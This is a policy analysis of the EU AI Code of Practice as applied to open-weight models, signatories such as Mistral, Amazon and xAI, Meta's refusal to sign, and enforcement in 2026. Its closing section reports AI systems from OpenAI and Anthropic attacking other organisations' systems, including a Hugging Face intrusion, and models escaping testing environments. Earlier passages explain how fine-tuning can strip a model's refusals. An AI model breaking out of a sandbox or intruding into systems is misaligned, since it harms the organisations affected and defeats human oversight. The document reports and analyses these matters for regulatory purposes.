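Updating safeguards has a similar problem. Filters on a developer's servers do not cover copies that run elsewhere. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests affects every copy, but a user can retrain the model to comply. Removing dangerous material from the training data usually lasts longer, because a user would have to train the model on the missing material. This works better for specialised knowledge of pathogens than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

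Tracing an incident is harder when a model's weights are open. Someone who runs the model privately keeps the only record of the conversation, and may have altered the model first. The developer may never learn that its model was involved, and if it does, it only has to report what it knows. Investigators, however, can test the published version themselves for as long as anyone has a copy.

### What must happen before release

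A company can tighten the filters on a closed model the same day it finds a flaw, but it may have no way to fix the flaw once it has published the weights, so it has to find flaws before release. The full risk assessment, the outside evaluation and the decision on acceptable risk are all due before the model goes on the market, and a developer can complete them for open and closed models alike.

The tests have to reflect what an attacker could do with the weights. The Code requires safeguards to be robust against attempts to remove them, such as retraining ("fine-tuning attacks"). Suppose a model refuses 97% of requests for help with an attack, but only 5% after someone spends €5,000 on retraining it. The decision to publish the weights should depend on the 5% figure, since a criminal group could easily afford the retraining.

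The safety margin for an open model also has to cover a longer period, because better software and new tools can make an old model more dangerous and the developer cannot respond by limiting access. If the developer expects retraining methods to become cheaper, it should assess the model against the methods it foresees.

The Code suggests that developers could reduce this risk by keeping the weights private at first. The developer offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if the results are reassuring. The developer keeps all its options open during the trial, but a trial of a few weeks may not reveal rare or sophisticated misuse.

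The extension of 15 business days for Model Reports is badly suited to open releases. If the AI Office finds a serious mistake in a closed model's tests after launch, the company can still restrict access. With an open model, people will have had three weeks to copy the weights. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking signatories not to use the extension for open releases.

### Does the Code disfavour open release?

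One could argue that the Code favours closed models as follows:

1. A signatory may proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable and will remain so.
2. The developer of a closed model can count on filters, account bans and withdrawal to keep them acceptable.
3. The developer of an open model gives up these tools at release.
4. It must therefore show that the model is acceptable without them, which is a higher standard for the same weights.
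5. A rule that sets a higher standard for one method of release disfavours that method.

The first three premises are correct, except for versions of the open model that the developer runs itself. The fourth is correct for models whose safety depends on controlling access. If a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon even with every safeguard removed, its developer would not need filters for that risk, and publishing the weights would not remove any needed protection against it.

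The usual reply to the fifth premise is that the Code regulates risk, and the method of release affects risk. The Code lists "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. It also requires safeguards to suit how the developer distributes the model. On this view, an open model faces a higher standard because releasing it openly adds risk.

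This reply is persuasive about risk but weaker on benefits, which the acceptance test in Commitment 4 does not mention. Open weights let researchers study a model closely and let a hospital keep patients' data on its own machines. A developer can count some benefits in its assessment because they lower risk. For example, open weights may help defenders find and repair software flaws, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. But a developer cannot offset a risk with cheaper software or greater independence from American suppliers. Such benefits do not count for closed models either, but open weights add benefits of their own, so supporters of open release have a reasonable complaint.

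The Code also lets developers of open-weight models stop protecting the weights on release day, while the developer of an equally capable closed model may have to maintain expensive defences for years.

### Slightly weaker and slightly stronger models

Suppose the best downloadable model scores 70 on a reliable measure of dangerous capability. Two signatories each plan to publish a model with systemic risk, one scoring 68 and the other 72.

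The weaker model is exempt from Commitment 6, so its developer does not need a Security Goal even during training. The other commitments apply in full unless the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model that scores 70 may not qualify as a reference. To qualify, it must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the Code's full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The weaker model's developer must also know enough about the reference model that it could have done the assessment itself, and the weights alone are not enough for that.

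If the model that scores 70 came from a company outside the Code in 2026, the developer of the weaker model would therefore still need outside evaluators, even though attackers can already download something better. If nobody has shown that the better model is safe, being slightly weaker is little evidence that the new model is safe. The developer can argue in its risk estimate that its own release adds little harm, but that doesn't automatically make the release acceptable under Commitment 4.

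The developer also cannot rely on a comparison with a closed model whose safety depends on server-side filters. The comparison covers safeguards as well as test scores, and those filters would not come with the open weights.

The stronger model must have full protection until release day, even if its developer always intended to publish it. Otherwise, a thief could release the weights before the developer had finished testing them. The model could still qualify as "similarly safe" if the developer has an eligible reference model, since the Code disregards minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.

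Publishing the stronger model also changes other companies' duties. A competitor whose closed model scores 71 had to protect it under Commitment 6, but is exempt now that anyone can download a model that scores 72.

The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare for the security exemption, so people could dispute the ranking of the models in the example. In results published by Amazon (2026), the ranking depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2%. On a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7% and Astra scored 67.9%. If OpenAI could choose the first test, it could call Astra "inferior" and stop applying the Code's security measures to it.

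Refusals can distort the comparison even more. Mistral reported in October that Astra scored near zero on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws because it refused. Yet OpenAI places Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and someone who stole the model could try to train the refusals away. The comparison should therefore use the abilities relevant to each systemic risk, measured with refusals removed as far as possible. A model should be exempt only if a single downloadable model is better on all of these abilities.

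### Mistral Large 4

Mistral has signed the Code, so the whole safety chapter applies to Large 4 if the model has systemic risk. Mistral does not appear to have published the model's total training compute, but two rough estimates put it near 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The first uses the hardware. Franzen reported about two months of training on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, while Mistral gives the number as 3,800. With the lower number, training would exceed the threshold if each chip averaged about 5 × 10^14 operations per second:

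3,800 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 10^25

That is about a fifth of a Blackwell chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and well-run training often reaches a higher share. This suggests that Large 4 is above the threshold.

The second estimate is less conclusive. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of text), and Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. To reach 10^25 operations, Mistral would have had to train it on about 34 trillion tokens. Some developers have used that much data, but others have built strong open models with less than half as much. Later training also counts under the Act, including the three weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral added before publishing the weights.

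The compute estimates make systemic-risk status plausible for Large 4 but do not establish it. The model is less likely to qualify on its capabilities alone, because the Act requires them to match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the blind code comparisons that Mistral published with the weights, graders preferred Large 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time.

Mistral's release of Large 4 followed the Code's suggestion to delay publishing the weights. The company opened a preview on 6 October and let security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with less moderation and greater cyber capabilities. It published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

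However, the model changed considerably during those three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. Tests on the early preview may therefore be a poor guide to the version people can now download. If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral had to complete a new full assessment of the improved version and update its Model Report before release.

Mistral also reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. The result is useful evidence about the model as Mistral supplied it, but does not show how often it would refuse them after retraining.

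With Large 3, Mistral published technical documentation and risk materials in an "AI Governance Hub", according to Red Hot Cyber. Such materials can contribute to a Model Report but do not replace one. If Mistral sent the AI Office a report on Large 4, that report would be confidential.

### Ergo and OpenAI's open models

Amazon, another signatory, released Ergo on 1 December 2026. The model has 55 billion active parameters, so by the same rule of thumb Amazon would have needed to train it on about 30 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. Amazon does not appear to have published enough information to show whether it did. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo beat Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at software engineering but was far behind both at scientific tasks, so its capabilities do not settle the question either.

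Amazon published a model card with Ergo's weights. If Ergo has systemic risk, Amazon also had to send the AI Office a Model Report by 1 December, or by 22 December if it used the 15-business-day extension. Amazon probably could not have relied on the security exemption before release, because although Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on some tests, Ergo scored higher on a set of Amazon's internal tasks (65.4% to 58.6%).

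OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, three days after the AI Act's duties began to apply. It reported that training the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took about 2.1 million hours of chip time. Even if every chip had run at its top 16-bit speed throughout, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The model therefore probably falls outside the safety chapter, unless OpenAI also has to count substantial computation used to create training data.

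Even so, OpenAI ran the kind of test that the Code would require for a more powerful open model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, and found that it still did not reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published this work along with a model card. The result is more informative than a refusal rate because it estimates what an attacker could achieve after removing the safeguards.

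### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had not signed the Code as of September 2026, according to the European Commission's list of signatories, but people in the EU can download their open models as easily as Mistral's.

Like any company that declines to sign, they still have to follow the AI Act, which applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If one of their models has systemic risk, they must also appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, so they may have little existing material to show that they comply.

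Some of their models may fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek reported training V3, one of the best open models when it was released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's newer models may have used much more. A capable model below the threshold could still qualify by the Act's other routes.

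Enforcement would be difficult even if a model clearly qualified. The Commission could fine the developer or order it to stop supplying the model, but copies would remain on other websites and on users' machines. The Commission has more influence over a developer that also sells access through its own servers in the EU, because it can restrict that service.

These releases also affect signatories, because the security exemption applies regardless of who published the more capable model or whether anyone assessed its risks. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better than a signatory's in every relevant respect, the signatory no longer has to protect its weights under Commitment 6. The signatory must still test its model, justify the remaining risk and send the AI Office a Model Report, none of which Moonshot has agreed to do under the Code.

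## What signing, partly signing and refusing show

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have not signed the Code. Meta publicly refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's and xAI's decisions are weak evidence of how well a company manages risk, though commentators have treated them as signs of what the companies think about regulation, copyright or safety.

### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. Six of them were in the SaferAI study: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. The other fifteen were Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI, which was also in the study, separately because it signed only part of the Code. It did not list the other five companies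 in the study: G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia.

An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names. Eight no longer appear (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing), and AI Studio Delta has joined. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so some of the eight may have left by choice. None of the eight had published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments.

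The safety chapter has little practical effect for most companies on the list. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers can choose whether to sign that chapter if they neither develop nor intend to develop a model with systemic risk. A signature from Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, is therefore almost no evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

Some of the largest signatories also had reservations. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that when Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, it warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. A company that dislikes the rules can still sign because it considers the Code the least burdensome way to follow them.

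### Meta's objections

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two main objections, that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

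LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* reports that Kaplan also cited a letter in which more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on its AI rules. He shared their concern that over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* includes this passage alongside Smith's comments.

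Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories commit to things that Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention, such as setting acceptance criteria in advance. The European Commission rejects the claim that the Code exceeds the Act, saying that the Code neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. This is formally correct, since a provider can decline to sign and comply in another way.

Such requirements go beyond the Act if a company could fulfil its general duties without them. A company could hardly show that it had adequately mitigated a risk without deciding how much risk was acceptable, so the chapter's acceptance criteria are easy to defend. Kaplan's objection is stronger against finer details, such as the requirement to submit at least five random samples from each relevant test, because other methods might serve the same purpose.

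Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that providers had obtained "important concessions" during the drafting and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Chatham House's expert comment *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the Code would be valuable for global governance.

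Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty has become stronger since 2025, because EU legislators have confirmed that following the Code creates no presumption of conformity. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry said the final text left key questions unanswered. A company outside the Code also has to work out for itself what would satisfy the Commission.

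### xAI's partial signature

xAI, now part of SpaceX, took a different position on 31 July 2025. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety chapter. In the statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI described other requirements in the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It singled out the copyright provisions as over-reach.

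xAI did not sign the Code's transparency and copyright chapters, so it cannot use the Code to show that it meets its duties in those areas. The AI Act still requires xAI to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of its training data and prepare technical documentation. xAI must persuade the AI Office by other means that it has done so adequately.

### Four explanations for staying out

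Meta's statement best fits the explanation that the company refused to sign as a protest against regulation. InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU’s AI Code of Practice* reports that Will Shanklin, writing for the technology site Engadget, placed the refusal among earlier disputes between Meta and EU regulators. Kaplan criticised Europe's general direction on AI, and the businesses' letter that Kaplan cited asked for a delay rather than changes to particular Measures.

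Meta might also have wanted to defend open release. It was known for its downloadable Llama models, and parts of the safety chapter, such as recalling a model, are hard to apply once the weights are public. But Kaplan did not give this reason in the statements quoted in the press. Mistral, which also publishes weights, had already signed when Meta refused, and Amazon signed too, so other developers of open models did not find open release a sufficient reason to stay out.

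xAI signed only the safety chapter and gave its objection to the copyright rules as the reason. Lawyers at William Fry also saw the copyright chapter as imposing stricter rules. An objection to copyright rules cannot fully explain Meta's refusal, since Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. The Commission has set no deadline for signing, but Meta had still not signed that chapter by September 2026. This suggests that Meta objects to the safety chapter as well, or to taking part in the Code at all.

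In its guidance, the Commission describes signatories as more transparent and deserving of more trust, and expects to understand less about how other companies comply. It does not give the most damaging explanation for not signing, which is that a company's safety practices are too weak. Meta's published framework provides some evidence for and against this explanation. The framework left out loss of control, which the Code requires every signatory to analyse, but Meta did better than most companies at modelling how its models could cause a catastrophe.

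xAI's record shows why a signature is also poor evidence of strong practice. Its draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and that xAI removed them from the final framework in August. xAI published that final version less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter.

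### Do signatories have better frameworks?

If signing reflected stronger safety practices, signatories should score higher in the SaferAI study. The table groups the twelve companies by whether they signed the Code or, in xAI's case, its safety chapter. The medians and means are based on the companies' overall scores.

| Group | Scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16%, Cohere 8% | 18% | 21% |
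| Non-signatories | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% | 16% | 16% |

The signatories' median is only two points higher. Meta scored above five of the seven signatories, including xAI and Google DeepMind, though it beat Google DeepMind by only one point. Cohere, a signatory, scored lowest.

The difference between the means is larger, but it comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the signatories' mean also falls to 16%.

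Pairing each signatory with each non-signatory gives 35 comparisons. The signatory scored higher in 21, lower in 13 and the same in one. This apparent modest advantage could be due to chance, because splitting the same twelve companies at random into groups of seven and five would produce a count at least this uneven more than half the time.

The sample also leaves out companies that had not published a framework, including six that had promised one under the Seoul commitments: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the six, only Mistral has signed the Code. Counting all six as 0% would leave the signatories' median at 18% but reduce the non-signatories' median to 5%. This assumption is crude, because a company can manage risk without publishing a framework, but under it the two groups no longer look nearly equal.

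Timing is another problem in measuring the effect of signing. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025, OpenAI in April and Anthropic in May, all before the Code came out in July. Signing could not have improved these frameworks, so the comparison can show at most whether companies with better frameworks were more willing to sign.

Companies may also have had different reasons for not signing. Meta considered the Code and rejected it. A company that sells few or no general-purpose models in the EU may have had little reason to sign, and its absence from the list of signatories would not be a refusal.

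The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, not what companies do. Similarly, a company's signature doesn't show that it follows the Code; someone has to check its conduct.

A company could sign the code in July 2025 with much of the safety chapter still to implement. The Commission promised that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not accuse them of violating the AI Act over the unfinished commitments. It gave the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example of work that might take time.

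### What a company must do without the Code

A company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. In its FAQ, the European Commission also expects the company to explain how those measures fulfil its duties under the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code.

The table illustrates how part of such an analysis might look for Meta, based on its July 2025 framework and the outside assessments of it. Meta may have changed its practices since then.

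| Requirement in the Code | What Meta's framework offered | What Meta would still need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse all four named risks | No coverage of loss of control | How it assesses that risk, or why it need not |
| Model and estimate each risk | Published scenarios for each catastrophe | How likely and how severe each one is |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | A rule for withholding models that give significant help | What counts as "significant", and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
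| Define a Security Goal and meet it | Limits on access at each capability level | Which attackers it must stop, and how |

Meta would not have to close every gap the way a signatory would. It could argue, for instance, that its limits on access protect model weights as effectively as the measures the Code lists. The Commission would judge that argument against the AI Act, but the Code would still be the obvious point of comparison.

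*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes the Code as more or less a manual for compliance that shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. On this view, a company that refuses to sign gains flexibility but cannot ignore the Code. Prović is an AI Office official, but the policy brief does not represent the Commission's position.

The Commission warns that developers that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life. It will typically need more detail from them, including about changes to existing models. A signatory can explain such a change in a Model Report, whose contents the Code already specifies, while a non-signatory may first have to explain its own reporting system before officials can assess the change.

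The extra work also falls on the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety shortly before its powers took effect. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100. A team that small would struggle to examine many companies that each used a different method, so the threat of closer scrutiny depends partly on few large developers staying out.

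Meta and xAI do not have to complete this work for all their models at once. The AI Act's grace period for older models would cover Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4 if they were on sale in the EU before 2 August 2025.

### What Meta and xAI have disclosed since

Meta dated version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan announced that the company would not sign the Code. Meta therefore still had public commitments on severe risks after it rejected the Code. Meta has since moved up in the Future of Life Institute's index, although that index covers much more than the Code.

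xAI's disclosures have also expanded, and its card for Grok 4.20 covered all four of the risks named in the safety chapter. That is closer to what xAI accepted when it signed, but a public card does not establish that xAI has sent the AI Office an adequate Model Report.

Outsiders cannot see what Meta or xAI has filed with the AI Office. Comparing a gap analysis by Meta with a Model Report by xAI would test their different choices much better than comparing their public statements.

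### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover both signatories and non-signatories. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include evaluating a model before release. Detailed rules followed on 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules govern how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. They also let a company see the case file and respond to preliminary findings in proceedings that could end in a fine.

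The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The requests suggested that the Office now expected companies to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with the obligations its three chapters cover.

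Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety and security, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
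- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These subjects closely match the Code's requirements on security, external evaluation and monitoring. A signatory should already have had much of the answer in its framework and Model Reports.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but not every provider had, because the Commission had already held close discussions with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The public record therefore does not show whether Meta received more questions than the signatories did.

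The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. The Code has fewer signatories than that, so some of the requests must have gone to companies that had not signed it. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

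Mätzler lists other channels the AI Office has opened for gathering information: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These could matter most for non-signatories, whose practices the AI Office knows less about. A business that builds on one of Meta's models can report a suspected breach whether or not Meta has signed.

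Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission was demanding information from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about attacks by their AI systems. On the same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel that the August requests had covered security, including whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape.

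OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, but the incidents still happened and both companies still faced questions. OpenAI's signature also did not ensure that legislators felt well informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. OpenAI did report that incident to the AI Office, so the complaint may be about how quickly it did so.

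The Commission focused on these two companies in response to incidents that had become public, and it would have had reason to question any provider whose models broke into other organisations' systems. Its focus therefore does not show that signatories are less safe than non-signatories. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

The inquiries could also clarify what the AI Act requires of companies outside the Code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The answer would apply to Meta as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic.
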